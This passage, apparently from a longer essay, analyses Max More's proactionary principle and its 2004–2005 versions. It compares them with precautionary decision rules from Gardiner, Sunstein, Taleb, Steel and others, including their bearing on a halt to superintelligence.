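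Extropy Institute's *Conferences & Summits* describes a 2001 conference as part of a "cultural counter-offensive" against critics of biotechnology and life extension. The institute objected, for example, to the bioethicist Daniel Callahan's call to make longevity research "socially despicable", and to a remark by Audrey Chapman, of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, that it was "evil" to focus energy on trying to live past 80.

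In October 2003 President George W. Bush's bioethics council gave them something new to criticize, a report called *Beyond Therapy* about using medicine to improve healthy people. Leon Kass, who chaired the council, told SAGE Crossroads, a forum on ageing, that the desires behind such uses were "for the most part, perfectly reasonable". But the council had doubts about "ageless bodies". The science journalist Ronald Bailey lists some of them in *For Enhancing People*: people with much longer lives might lose their sense of urgency, take less interest in having children and keep the next generation from taking their places. The council conceded that the advantages might outweigh the dangers for one individual considered alone.

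These worries are about what would happen if life extension worked, while the precautionary principle is about the chance that a technology will do unexpected damage. A rule about who must prove such damage cannot settle whether a very long life would be good for people, so the proactionary principle that came out of the Summit was a reply to only some of the critics who had provoked it.

The institute had already announced its conclusion. Its *Artists for Smart Biotechnology! Press Release* (2004), issued on 14 February, the day before the debate opened, promised a "ProActionary Statement" against both *Beyond Therapy* and the precautionary principle. A week later, Extropy Institute (2004) said again that the keynotes would counter the council's report.

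More names ten keynote participants in *The Proactionary Principle*: himself, Bailey, the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the ageing researcher Aubrey de Grey, the nanotechnology author Robert Freitas, Christine Peterson of the Foresight Institute, the law professor Michael Shapiro, Gregory Stock and Roy Walford of the University of California, Los Angeles, and the institute's president, Natasha Vita-More, who chaired the event. The institute had also announced the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, the biologist Lee Silver and the biotechnology executive Michael West as keynotes, but More lists them only as supporters.

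Some of the speakers took the dangers of technology seriously. In *Statement for Extropy Institute Vital Progress Summit*, Kurzweil (2004) warned of engineered pathogens, self-replicating nanorobots and "unfriendly" AI. He still opposed giving up whole fields of research, because he thought the work would continue underground and responsible researchers would fall behind in developing defences.

In *Caution and the Way Forward* (May 2004), More explained the opposition largely by temperament. He attributed it to "a deep metaphysical and existential anxiety" and described Kass as someone "not born" a lover of progress. He added that human ancestors had lived so close to disaster that great caution helped them survive and became common. This is a guess about the critics' motives and doesn't answer their arguments. Kass could be anxious by nature and still be right that a society of very old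 people would resist change.

### From seven points to ten

More published version 1.0 in 2004 as a draft for public comment. It has a short statement of the principle followed by seven points. Fight Aging!, a website for supporters of life extension, welcomed it that May in a post titled *The Proactionary Principle*, partly for its "snappy name". Version 1.2, *The Proactionary Principle* (2005), is dated 29 July 2005. Its introduction refers to nine component principles, but the text lists ten. On 8 November, More sent the institute's mailing list an "almost-final" draft, also with ten principles, and said the principle was now the centre of a book he was writing (More 2005, *The Proactionary Principle*).

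| Subject | Version 1.0, 2004 | Version 1.2, July 2005 | Draft of November 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burden of proof | On those who propose restrictions | Same | Same |
| Evidence | Available science, allowing for common biases | Adds explicit forecasts, disinterested experts and review panels | Same as July |
| Alternatives | Count lost opportunities and the risks of substitutes | Adds every reasonable alternative, including no action | Adds interactions with other factors |
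| Openness | No clause | Consider everyone affected and accept their input | Same as July |
| Simplicity | No clause | Use methods no more complex than necessary | Same as July |
| Known and hypothetical threats | Known threats come first | Same | Moves into the list of priorities |
| Natural and technological risks | Treat them on the same basis | Same | Same |
| When to restrict | Only if probability and severity are both significant | Same | Same |
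| Priorities | For choosing among restrictions | For choosing among ways to reduce side effects | Same as July, with known threats added |
| Trade-offs | No clause | No clause | Respect differing values and let people make their own trade-offs where feasible |
| Review | No clause | Set a trigger for reconsidering the decision | Same as July |

The opening statement also changed. In version 1.0 the value of innovation creates duties "when restrictive measures are proposed", so the duties fall only on people who want restrictions. From July 2005 they also fall on those deciding whether and how to develop or deploy a technology. In the ending, More replaced "Protect people's freedom" to experiment and innovate with the softer "Give a high priority" to that freedom.

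The burden of proof hardly changed at all. Version 1.0 begins with the value of "People's freedom to innovate technologically" and concludes: "The burden of proof therefore belongs to those who propose restrictive measures." In 2005 More replaced "People's" with "Our" and left the conclusion alone. He kept it in substance in *The Proactionary Principle (March 2008)* and again in More's later chapter on the principle. (The sociologist Steve Fuller has since used the word "proactionary" in a different sense.)

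The new clauses made the principle more balanced, but they had gaps. The 2005 review clause requires a date far enough ahead that conditions may have changed, but it sets no latest date, so a review held after permanent damage would satisfy it. In 2008, More fixed this by adding that the review must come soon enough for "effective and affordable corrective action".

The clause on objective methods relies heavily on forecasts, which are least reliable when a risk is new. The programmer Hal Finney (2005), replying in the thread *The Proactionary Principle*, supported the draft but pointed out that forecasts built from imagined scenarios are prone to bias. He also saw no agreement on whether the history of earlier technologies is a good guide to a new one.

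### Neutral clauses and clauses that set a default

Someone who only wants to compare costs and benefits could accept most of this text. They would also consider every reasonable option, count what would be lost by giving up a technology, treat a poison the same way whether it was manufactured or natural, and keep any restriction in proportion to the harm it is likely to prevent. Finney thought most of the principle's advice amounted to "risk-neutral" regulation, which weighs possible gains and losses equally. In a July 2005 lecture, More (2006) likewise described the principle as "neither inherently biased against innovation nor against caution".

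But four of its provisions favour innovation. The most obvious is the burden of proof, which More places on the people who want a restriction. The threshold rule from the first section does not settle what to do when the evidence cannot show whether the probability of harm is above or below the threshold. Under More's principle, the technology then goes ahead because the people who want to restrict it have failed to make their case.

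Another is the test for considering a restriction at all, which requires both significant probability and significant severity. More never says how large a probability has to be to count as significant. A cost-benefit analyst multiplies probability by severity, so an enormous harm can make up for a small probability. Suppose that a restriction costs $2 million and removes a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $10 billion. It prevents an expected loss of $10 million, five times its cost. But if 1 in 1,000 isn't significant, More's test rules out the restriction without comparing those two amounts.

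Under the same clause, decision-makers should discount harms that people can adapt to, provided the activity also brings benefits. This is partly right, since a possible harm of 9 that would shrink to 3 once people adjusted should be counted as 3. With a benefit of 1 and equal weight on the two errors, that change raises the threshold from 10% to 25%. But people can also adapt to a restriction, for example by inventing substitutes, and the clause includes no discount for that. People's ability to adapt to a harm also does not depend on whether the activity causing it brings benefits.

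The remaining provision, which version 1.2 calls triage, puts "known and proven threats" ahead of "hypothetical risks". This is sensible for a hospital with too few doctors, but a new technology has only hypothetical risks at first, so its dangers always start with lower priority. The economics site Econlib (2007) nonetheless listed triage among the best parts of the principle and praised More's attention to the unseen progress that people lose when they prevent change.

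### A technology that might cause ruin

More knew that some technologies might do unlimited damage. In the July 2005 lecture, nine days before the date of version 1.2, More said nanotechnology's risks ranged up to "huge world-eating problems". For example, a tiny machine that copies itself from whatever material it touches might clean up polluted land, or it might escape and consume everything alive, and nobody can estimate how likely that is.

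Suppose a government can pay to contain these machines or to treat a disease that already kills many people, but not both. Some of More's criteria favor containment, while others favor treatment.

| Criterion | Priority it gives to containing the machine |
|---|---|
| Known threats before hypothetical ones | Low, because nobody has shown that an escape would happen |
| Immediate threats before distant ones | Low, if the machine is decades away |
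| More certain threats before less certain ones | Low, because the probability is unknown |
| Irreversible impacts before transient ones | High, because extinction is permanent |
| Highest expected value | Unknown, because it depends on the missing probability |

The better choice depends on how much containment lowers the chance of an escape. Suppose the treatment would save 50,000 lives, and an escape would kill all 6.5 billion people alive in 2005. If containment lowers the chance of an escape by 1 in 10,000, it saves an expected 650,000 lives and is much the better choice. If it lowers the chance by 1 in a million, it saves an expected 6,500, and the treatment is better. The two are equal at 1 in 130,000, and nobody has the evidence to say whether containing the machine would lower the chance by more or less than that.

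Treating the order of the criteria as a ranking is one way to resolve the conflict, since More writes "prioritize decision criteria as follows". In the November draft, immediacy and proof come before irreversibility, so the disease would take priority however large the catastrophe. The criteria could instead be factors to weigh together, but More gives no weights. A reader of Econlib's post, conchis, suggested adding "ceteris paribus" ("other things being equal") to some of them. This would make the wording more accurate, but other things are not equal here, because the less certain threat is also the irreversible one.

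Whether anyone may build the machine is a separate question, and the text leans towards allowing it. Opponents of the machine bear the burden of proof and must show that the probability of disaster is significant. A sympathetic reader could argue that even a tiny chance of extinction is significant because so much is at stake. That reading would let the test cover small risks of extinction, but it would merge probability with severity, which More lists as separate requirements.

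Eliezer Yudkowsky (2005), a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, raised the problem of ruin in another reply to *The Proactionary Principle* thread on the day More sent out the draft. He accepted the proactionary principle for medicines. He argued that humanity survives tens of millions of deaths every year, so approving drugs that occasionally kill a few thousand people can be right if they save many more. He thought the precautionary principle killed more people than that, "but silently".

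Yudkowsky called the proactionary principle "the creed of someone who can never really be hurt". Extinction can happen only once, and he compared humanity to a person who never ages but can still die in an accident. If the chance of a fatal accident is 1% a year (an invented figure), this person has about a 37% chance of surviving a century and less than a 1% chance of surviving five centuries. Likewise, a species can last only if its period of danger is short.

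Yudkowsky wanted a permissive rule for drugs and, because of the size of the harm, a far stricter one for threats to human existence. This is hard to explain as a general fear of technology. In his later chapter, More replied to worries of this kind that people should discuss extinction risks, including risks from AI, without becoming "obsessive" about them, and that "Stopping progress to eliminate risk is itself risky." He argued that if some group is going to develop a superbug, for instance, others had better develop ways to detect and defeat it. That argument is reasonable where the danger will come anyway and a defence is possible. It doesn't help with a machine that nobody else is building, and it doesn't resolve the conflict between the criteria.

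### More's six objections to precaution

Versions 1.0 and 1.2 contain the same six objections to the precautionary principle. The first is that its supporters assume the worst about a technology but expect no disaster from doing without it. The second is that speculative dangers draw money and attention away from established ones such as infection and hunger. This is a good argument about how to spend a public health budget, but a weaker one against banning an untested product, since the ban may cost that budget very little.

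The third objection is that supporters of the precautionary principle treat regulation as harmless, although it can damage health by making people poorer. Sunstein's paralysis argument relies on the same fact, but More uses it to argue that the principle is one-sided. In a later essay, *The Perils of Precaution*, More (2010) gives the example of Chagas' disease, an insect-borne infection that by his figures killed 50,000 people a year in Latin America. Scientists hoped to fight it with genetically modified insects and bacteria, but a precautionary regulator might refuse to let them release any.

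More's fourth objection is that the principle ignores the benefits of technology and favours nature over humanity. He cites the biochemist Bruce Ames, who found that almost all human exposure to dangerous chemicals is to natural ones, although the public mainly fears synthetic ones. His fifth objection is that the principle "illegitimately" shifts the burden of proof onto innovators, and his sixth is that it conflicts with the common law.

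More directs these objections at "all versions" of the principle, which goes too far. One of the two formulations he relies on would permit no new technology without scientific proof "that no harm" will result, and he names no source for it. He also quotes the Rio Declaration's requirement that measures be cost-effective, but then argues as if no version had such a requirement. The third and fourth objections also do not apply to the European Commission's guidelines, which require a comparison of costs and benefits.

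More's better reply is about how people use the precautionary principle. In his 2005 lecture he admitted that it does not explicitly favour nature over humanity, but said that people use it that way. In his 2010 essay he complained that the Commission kept its restrictions on hormone-treated beef even after the World Trade Organization found that the Commission's favoured studies showed no real harm. That is fair evidence against the principle's users, but by the same standard, anyone judging More's proactionary principle would also have to consider how companies with a product to sell would use it.

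### The burden of proof in More's own principle

More's complaint about the burden of proof could also be made against his own principle. He objects that activists can "impose their values" without evidence and without answering for the results, but under the principle's first clause, a company can expose people to an untested technology without giving any evidence that it is safe. He also complains that the word "precautionary" makes one side look responsible and the other reckless. But in 2008 he summed up his own principle as "Progress should not bow to fear", which makes his opponents look like cowards.

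Max More also objects that precaution is presented as a neutral procedure but gives "the trump card to the status quo". His own principle gives that advantage to the innovator. Brian Tomasik argues in *Precautionary Principle vs. Expected Values* that a strong burden of proof in either direction can lead to extreme conclusions. Tomasik prefers to compare expected values, and thinks this still justifies great caution about novel and transformative technologies.

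Calling the shift illegitimate assumes that the burden of proof belonged with the restricters to begin with. In the clause itself, More argues for this only by saying that the freedom to innovate is valuable, and therefore those who would restrict it must prove their case. A supporter of precaution could equally say that health is valuable, and therefore those who put it at risk must prove theirs. More needs a reason to treat the freedom to innovate differently. The clause doesn't give one, but his writings suggest three.

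One argument for putting the burden of proof on those who want restrictions is that restrictions, unlike permissions, force people. Those who want to use force should have to justify it, much as a prosecutor has to prove guilt. In his May 2004 essay, More pointed out that nobody planned to impose life extension on its critics, and asked for the same freedom in return. This argument is persuasive for an experimental drug, because the patients who take it have agreed to bear most of the risk. It is much less persuasive for a self-copying machine, whose builders would impose a risk on everyone else. More's clause on trade-offs has the same limit, because people can choose their own level of risk from a drug but cannot opt out of the risk from a machine that might consume the planet.

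Another defence comes from the common law. People may generally act without first proving that their actions are safe, but they are liable for the injuries they cause, especially if they could have foreseen them. More compares precaution to a court order that stops an activity before any harm is done, but without a court having heard the evidence. Stephen Gordon, commenting on Fight Aging!'s post in 2004, illustrated the legal approach with a formula from the American judge Learned Hand, under which a person is negligent if they fail to take a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the loss. A factory that declines to spend $5,000 to remove a 1% chance of a $1 million accident is negligent, because the expected loss is $10,000.

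Under this system innovators can't simply ignore danger, because they expect to pay for the harm they cause. This is a serious answer to the charge that More's clause lets them ignore it. But liability is weakest against novel risks. If it depends on whether people could have foreseen the harm, an innovator owes little when nobody could. A company also cannot pay more in damages than it is worth, and after an extinction nobody would be left to sue it. Hand's formula also requires a probability, so it cannot decide cases where the probability is unknown, which are the ones where the burden of proof matters most.

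The best of the three defences is that people learn by acting. More argued that nobody can meet a demand for proof before any trial, because "we cannot provide proof of safety for anything without trying it out". Doctors discovered some blood groups only by giving transfusions. In More's account, after a patient died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania in 1999, the US Food and Drug Administration reacted so cautiously that it set the field back by years. He thinks the agency could have required better-informed consent or extra safeguards instead.

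Holm and Harris had made a similar case about research in 1999, but More uses it to draw a conclusion about the burden of proof. People who wrongly allow a technology can see the damage and stop, but if they wrongly hold one back, they may never find out. A supporter of precaution can accept this reasoning without first agreeing that innovation matters more than safety. However, the reasoning supports trials more strongly than general sale.

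The argument from learning also requires that people survive their mistakes. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorts dangers by how many people they affect and whether the victims can endure the harm. A thinning ozone layer is global but endurable, and people who notice the damage can change course. An existential risk is global and terminal. If the first trial of the self-copying machine could end in an escape, an error would leave no one to learn from it, so the argument gives no reason to make the machine's opponents prove their case first.

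## Attempts to state either principle without assuming the answer, 2006 to 2021

Max More puts the burden of proof on people who want a restriction, and the Wingspread statement puts it on people who want the technology. Neither gives opponents a reason to accept this. Several writers have since looked for a rule that both sides could accept before knowing which side it favours. Three tests help in judging their proposals.

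A rule passes the swap test if it still works when someone describes the restriction as the risky new act. Banning a vaccine for 20 years may be at least as unusual as selling it, and may kill more people. If the ban counts as an activity that threatens health, the Wingspread statement requires the ban's supporters to prove that it is safe, so the verdict depends on which act someone calls "the activity". More's clause avoids this problem only because it protects technological innovation and no other kind. A new kind of moratorium is an innovation in policy, but the clause doesn't give its supporters freedom to experiment with it.

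The remedy test requires a rule to apply to its own remedy. Strong precaution fails because a ban can also do harm, which is Sunstein's paralysis argument. A permissive rule fails if it relies on later inventions to repair the damage without requiring evidence that they will work.

Under the open-values test, a rule must state its value premises so that an opponent can see what to reject. A regulator who restricts every "significant" risk, and privately counts a 2% chance of harm as significant, fails this test because the word hides a judgement about how much each kind of error matters. A rule can pass all three tests and still be bad advice. For example, a rule that decided whether to allow each new technology by tossing a coin would pass.

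### Gardiner's core principle

*A core precautionary principle* (2006), by the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, starts from maximin, a rule in decision theory for choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, ignoring all other outcomes. Gardiner illustrates it with a choice between two offers, which Sunstein quotes in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024). Under offer A, you either receive $100 or get shot. Under offer B, you either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the odds, B is the maximin choice, and most people would take it.

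Maximin is a poor rule in general. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which one option yields 7 or 6 and another yields 15 or 5. Maximin picks the first, giving up a possible 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. Gardiner therefore limited the rule to cases that meet four conditions, which he adapted from the political philosopher John Rawls:

- Nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
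- The people deciding care little for gains above the minimum that the cautious option secures.
- The other options have outcomes that these people cannot accept.
- The threats are realistic.

Gardiner's everyday example is buying insurance. He thought climate change also met the conditions, partly because the cost of stabilising emissions, though large, seemed manageable for the world economy.

The principle passes the swap test, because maximin compares worst outcomes without regard to which option is new. It also passes the remedy test, because the precaution is itself one of the options and qualifies only if its own worst outcome is acceptable. The value premises in two of the conditions are explicit, since "care little" and "cannot accept" are judgements about what matters.

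The requirement that a threat be "realistic" is hard to reconcile with the condition that nobody has reliable probabilities because, as Sunstein notes, anyone who dismisses a threat as unrealistic has already made some judgement of its probability. Hopster lists other names for the requirement, including Henry Shue's "anti-paranoia requirement", but they don't specify how plausible a threat has to be. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Resnik would look for scientific arguments, such as whether the threat has precedents and fits with what scientists already know, and he holds that a threat can be plausible even if it is very unlikely. His test is more useful for engineered viruses, which have natural relatives, than for superintelligence, which has none.

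Halt advocates and accelerationists could each dispute some of the conditions for superintelligence.

| Gardiner's condition | A halt advocate | An accelerationist |
|---|---|---|
| No reliable probabilities | Disputes it if they are confident that ruin is likely | Disputes it if they are confident that ruin is extremely unlikely |
| Little concern for gains above a secure minimum | Accepts it if a halt only postpones the gains | Disputes it, because the gains are enormous and people will die waiting for them |
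| Unacceptable outcomes under the alternatives | Accepts it, because one outcome is extinction | May accept it, but adds that a halt has unacceptable outcomes too |
| Realistic threats | Accepts it | Disputes it if they consider extinction by AI far-fetched |

A halt advocate can dispute the first condition with little harm to their case. Someone who puts the probability of extinction at 50% will restrict superintelligence under the threshold rule at almost any error weight, so they do not need a special rule for missing probabilities.

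The condition about gains is harder to meet. Sunstein expects that eliminating AI's worst cases would also eliminate "extraordinary gains" in money, health and safety. A halt advocate can answer that a prohibition with a condition for lifting it, like the one Russell signed, only delays those gains. That answer works for humanity as a whole, but less well for someone whose illness AI might have cured in time.

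A halt must also secure the minimum specified in the condition. It does so only if it holds everywhere, because a superintelligence built by a rival could be just as deadly. Whether governments could enforce such a halt is a factual question, and people who want the same things can disagree about it.

Critics also object that the principle is true but trivial, because people would already remove a possible catastrophe if they had to give up almost nothing to do it. Daniel Steel adds in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* that Gardiner's conditions make the decision so easy that many rival rules give the same answer, so easy cases don't show which rule to follow in hard ones. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) rejects the search for a single core and argues that a few precautionary practices from navigation match people's intuitions better.

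Aldred, another defender of maximin, makes the principle less trivial by reading the condition about gains differently. On this reading, some outcomes are so bad that no gain can outweigh them, so people may have to give up large benefits. But accelerationists reject that premise. Gardiner's own version is more useful for finding where two people disagree than for deciding what they should do.

### Sunstein's limited case for avoiding the worst

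Sunstein, who had argued that the strong principle forbids everything, later defended a limited one. *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein 2006) gave three grounds for precautions against worst cases. People sometimes underestimate the expected loss from a catastrophe. Politicians put off measures that cost money now and bring benefits much later. And in some cases there are no probabilities to work with. The first two are mistakes, so even someone who considers too much caution as bad as too little has a reason to correct them.

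In *Averting Catastrophe* (2021), Sunstein argued that governments may need maximin when officials lack important information and the worst case is disastrous enough. Some economists deny that officials are ever in this position. Milton Friedman held that we may treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event. In the 2024 article, Sunstein replies that an observer could also infer probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about cars and strangers, even though the dogs face real uncertainty. He adds that pure uncertainty is rare in regulation, since officials can often give at least a range.

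Even without probabilities, officials can ask how much worse the worst case is than other bad outcomes, and what they would lose by avoiding it. Sunstein imagines a technology whose best outcome is a net benefit of $2 billion a year and whose worst is a net loss of $10 million. Under maximin it would be banned, which makes little sense if the country can easily absorb the loss. The same reasoning can also support a bold choice. If two options have similar worst cases but one has a far better best case, Sunstein would choose that one.

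This approach passes the swap test and the remedy test because officials examine the best and worst outcomes of both restricting and allowing a technology. They also consider other uses for the money. A government that paid whatever it took to prevent ten catastrophes of unknown probability might have nothing left for an ordinary disaster with a 90% chance of happening.

Sunstein argues that maximin makes most sense when one option has a much worse worst case, the possible gains are similar, and following the rule sacrifices little. Its advice is less clear for superintelligence, which has a terrible worst case but may also bring enormous gains. Sunstein admits that decision theory cannot settle the hardest cases, but he still supports strong protective measures against catastrophes of unknown probability, including from AI, when it would be imprudent to wait and learn. If people end up taking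 too many precautions, he writes, "so be it". He is openly making a value judgment that taking too few precautions is much worse than taking too many, which an accelerationist has no reason to share.

Choosing a worst-case rule can itself introduce a value premise. In Sven Ove Hansson's example, reproduced in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a lake is dying. Adding iron acetate might save it, might be unnecessary because the lake will recover anyway, or might fail. The death of the lake counts as −12, and harm to the animals that drink the treated water counts as −5. The worst result of adding the chemical is −17, a dead lake and sick animals, while the worst result of doing nothing is −12. Someone following maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst result is least bad, would therefore do nothing.

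A rule called minimax regret gives the opposite answer. It measures how far each choice falls short of the best choice for the same state of the lake. If people add the chemical when it cannot help, they fall short by 5. If they do nothing when the chemical would have saved the lake, they fall short by 7, so under this rule they should add it. Its supporters like that it gives some weight to lost benefits, which maximin does not count. Hansson prefers maximin because he thinks precaution means avoiding the worst outcome.

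*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) separates two other premises that are easy to confuse. Ambiguity-aversion is a dislike of acting on unknown probabilities. Risk-avoidance means paying more attention to worse outcomes even when the probabilities are known. The paper argues that risk-avoidance supports the precautionary principle better.

Ambiguity aversion and unequal error weights lead to different decisions when the evidence improves. Suppose a technology's possible harm is nine times its possible benefit, and new studies narrow the probability of harm from 2%–30% to exactly 5%. Someone who weighs the errors equally and was cautious only because the range was wide can now allow the technology, since 5% is below their threshold of 10%. Someone with an error weight of 9, whose threshold is about 1.2%, will still restrict it. If halt advocates were merely averse to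 ambiguity, a precise and low estimate would change their minds.

### Taleb on repeated risks of ruin

Taleb and four co-authors disregard an action's potential gains when its worst case is ruin. They would require whoever proposes such an action to show with near-certainty that it is safe. For harms that stay local, they recommend ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

Part of their argument is about repetition. Let p be the probability that one exposure to a risk ends in ruin, and let n be the number of exposures. The chance of surviving one exposure is 1 − p. If the exposures are independent, the chance of surviving all of them is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of ruin at some point is

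1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each exposure carries a one-in-a-thousand risk of ruin, the chance of ruin over 1,000 exposures is about 63%. A person who accepts the risk once seems to have the same reason to accept it again. Taleb and his colleagues conclude that people should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if ruin were inevitable.

That conclusion holds only if the exposures continue without becoming much safer. If p is 0.001 and people take the risk once, the chance of ruin is 0.1%. If each exposure is half as dangerous as the one before, the total chance never exceeds 0.2%, however many there are. The argument is therefore stronger against a series of ever more capable AI systems than against a single dangerous step after which the risk falls, and which of these describes superintelligence is a factual question.

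They also argue that ruin lasts forever, so its harm is infinite. If ruin has any chance of happening, the expected harm is infinite and outweighs every finite benefit. In the threshold rule, an infinite H lowers the threshold to zero whatever the error weight, so on this view a cautious person and a permissive one must both restrict the technology.

But holding back a technology can also end in ruin. In *The Reversal Test*, the philosophers Bostrom and Ord (2006) point out that safely making people more intelligent might help them protect humanity against threats such as viral pandemics. Giving up such a technology leaves those threats in place. If both choices carry some chance of an infinite loss, the expected harm of each is infinite, and the calculation cannot rank them.

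Finite probabilities can still rank two options that both risk ruin. In an invented example, existing dangers give humanity a 0.1% chance of ruin each year. A new technology would cut this to 0.01% but carries a one-off 1% chance of causing ruin itself. Over ten years, the chance of ruin is about 1.0% without the technology and 1.1% with it. Over a century, it is about 9.5% without it and 2.0% with it. Someone who looks only at the 1% will hold the technology back, although over a century that makes ruin almost five times as likely. A halt advocate can accept the arithmetic and reply that superintelligence is much more dangerous than the technology in this example, or that it would not reduce the other dangers.

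Taleb and colleagues answer this objection by comparing the claim that the world needs genetically modified crops to prevent famine with urging people to play Russian roulette to escape poverty. They blame hunger on bad economic and agricultural policy, and write that the corn the United States turns into ethanol could feed two-thirds of a billion people. They dispute only one benefit of one technology, which doesn't show that restraint is always safe.

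Their view of remedies offers a better answer. They warn that a new intervention to prevent a disaster is likely to create unforeseen dangers, and they prefer to remove the cause of the threat. They also trust nature's track record, since life has survived trillions of natural variations over three billion years. This argument is persuasive where restraint returns people to conditions they have already survived, as with a decision not to plant a new crop. It is weaker against an existing danger that only a new technology could stop, and life's survival of natural variations is no evidence about engineered viruses.

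Their rule passes the open-values test, because they say openly that ruin outweighs everything. It passes the swap test and the remedy test only where one option can cause ruin and the other cannot. They say scientists can establish whether a harm would spread by studying how the parts of a system are connected, without estimating a probability. On that basis they apply the rule to genetically modified crops and exempt small amounts of nuclear power. But people can also misjudge whether a harm would spread. Other writers applied maximin to modified crops and nuclear power, and Sunstein says those examples now look "badly out of date".

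### Steel's consistency and efficiency

Steel designed a version of the precautionary principle for cases where both options carry risks. Steel keeps the Rio Declaration's point that uncertainty is no reason for inaction against a serious threat, along with Manson's three adjustable parts (harm, evidence and remedy), and adds proportionality, which has two requirements. Consistency requires that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution not also recommend against it. Efficiency requires people to prefer the less costly of the precautions that meet the consistency requirement.

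Selling the heart drug and withholding it might each cost hundreds of lives. A version of the principle that forbids any act that might do such harm rules out both, so it fails the consistency requirement. The regulator must require better evidence of harm. Suppose controlled trials have shown that the drug saves lives, while only a few case reports suggest the side effect. A version that forbids acts when trial evidence shows they would cause hundreds of deaths would forbid withholding the drug. If the evidence were reversed, the same version would forbid selling it.

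According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Steel limits people's freedom to pick a convenient version of the precautionary principle. They first choose a safety target and count any failure to meet it as the harm. They then choose the least demanding standard of evidence that still gives consistent advice, which favours precaution.

Steel also rejects Stephen John's argument that a government's duty not to cause harm outweighs its duty to do good. Steel points out that passing a regulation is itself an act, so the duty not to cause harm also covers people the regulation harms.

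The consistency requirement is the remedy test in another form, and it can rule out drastic measures taken in the name of safety. Steel's example is the US invasion of Iraq in 2003. If no version of the principle could consistently recommend a preemptive war in that situation, the principle cannot justify one. The same requirement applies to a ban on superintelligence. If a mere possibility of extinction is enough to forbid building it, then a possible route from the ban to extinction, such as a pandemic that AI would have stopped, is enough to forbid the ban. Supporters of the ban then have to show that there is better evidence for the danger they want to prevent.

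Steel's principle does less well on the open-values test. In a review for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Manson objects that Steel never explains what makes something a catastrophe. Steel counts climate change as one because many millions of people could suffer severe harm, but does not count a carbon tax that would reduce world output by 1% to 3.5% by 2050. Most readers will agree about these two cases but may disagree about a pause in AI that delays a cure for cancer by a decade, and the principle provides no way to compare such a delay with a small chance of extinction.

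Manson also complains that Steel's approach counts the same harm two or three times. Scientists may favour caution when they judge the evidence, governments when they choose a general approach to regulation, and regulators when they choose a rule for the particular product. If each of the three doubles the weight on harm, the combined weight is 8, even though nobody proposed that figure. With a harm nine times the benefit, the threshold then falls from 10% to about 1.4%. Deciding once how much weight to give harm, and recording that decision, would prevent the repeated counting.

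The swap test depends on what counts as a threat. If threats include a disease that an untested drug might cure, then uncertainty about the drug is no reason for inaction, and More could accept the principle. If only the technology can be a threat, the principle favours restriction from the start.

### The reversal test as a check on defaults

Bostrom and Ord were concerned with status quo bias, an irrational preference for whatever already exists. In one study they describe, researchers asked Californian electricity customers to choose among combinations of price and reliability. About 60% of those with reliable service preferred to keep it, and about 58% of those with unreliable but cheaper service preferred to keep that. Few people in either group preferred the other group's service.

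The reversal test applies to anything that can go up or down by degrees. Someone who thinks an increase would be bad is asked whether a decrease would be good. If they think both would be bad, they should explain why the present level happens to be the best available. Bostrom and Ord put this burden of proof on the defender of the present level because, they argue, only a few of the possible levels can be better than all their neighbours. An opponent can dispute that factual claim, but More's clause gives the innovator's critics no such claim to dispute.

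*Beyond Therapy*, the report that had provoked the transhumanists, comes close to applying the test. The bioethics council worried about much longer lives but said it would not favour shorter ones. It also denied that the present average was ideal. Bostrom and Ord reply that if longer and shorter lives would both be worse, the council needs to give a convincing argument for why the present maximum is right.

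People can often supply such an argument. The trouble of making a change may outweigh the benefit, as it might if the United States switched to metric units, or an increase may carry a large risk with only a small possible gain. Bostrom and Ord hold that uncertainty alone is not a reason to refuse a change, because the results may also be unexpectedly good. In their view, uncertainty supports keeping the present level only if the expected harm is greater than the expected benefit. That assumes an error weight of 1, but they add that intelligence enhancement would still be hard to oppose with a higher weight, because it might reduce other risks.

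The test can challenge either camp. A halt advocate who wants to freeze AI at its present capability should say why that level is better than a lower one. They might answer that existing systems have a track record, unlike much more capable ones. An accelerationist who opposes every new safety rule should say whether they would also repeal the existing ones and, if not, why today's rules are exactly strict enough. The test detects no status quo bias in someone who wants AI to be less capable than it is now, or who wants to abolish drug trials. It cannot show which direction is right, and it is less conclusive about very large changes.

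### The value of waiting

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher gave a reason for caution that requires no special fear of harm. They considered developments that people cannot undo, such as building on a wild area. If better information may arrive later, keeping the choice open has a value, which economists call option value, because a person who waits can still build but cannot restore the land after building.

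Suppose a technology has a 60% chance of turning out well, for a gain of 10, and a 40% chance of turning out badly, for a loss of 12. Going ahead now has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12 = 1.2. Waiting reduces the possible gain to 8. If people learn how the technology would turn out while they wait, they go ahead only in the good case, and waiting is worth 0.6 × 8 = 4.8. If they learn nothing, going ahead later is worth 0.6 × 8 − 0.4 × 12 = 0, the same as giving up.

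| Choice | If the outcome is good (60%) | If the outcome is bad (40%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act now | +10 | −12 | +1.2 |
| Wait and learn the outcome | +8 | 0 | +4.8 |
| Wait, learn nothing and then act | +8 | −12 | 0 |

The person in this example has an error weight of 1 throughout. They should wait if study will reveal the outcome and act now if it won't. If study might succeed, they should wait when its chance of success is above 25%, because a quarter of 4.8 is 1.2. So two people with the same values can favour opposite defaults if they expect different things from research.

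More disagrees with supporters of a pause about how much people learn by waiting. He thinks they learn about a technology mainly by trying it. Suppose that, in the example, people first introduce the technology at a tenth of full scale and extend it only if the outcome is good. A good outcome gives 1 from the trial and 7.2 from the later expansion, or 8.2 in total, and a bad one gives −1.2. This plan has an expected value of about 4.4, almost as much as waiting with perfect study and far more than waiting without learning. For most drugs and machines, this is a good argument for More's side.

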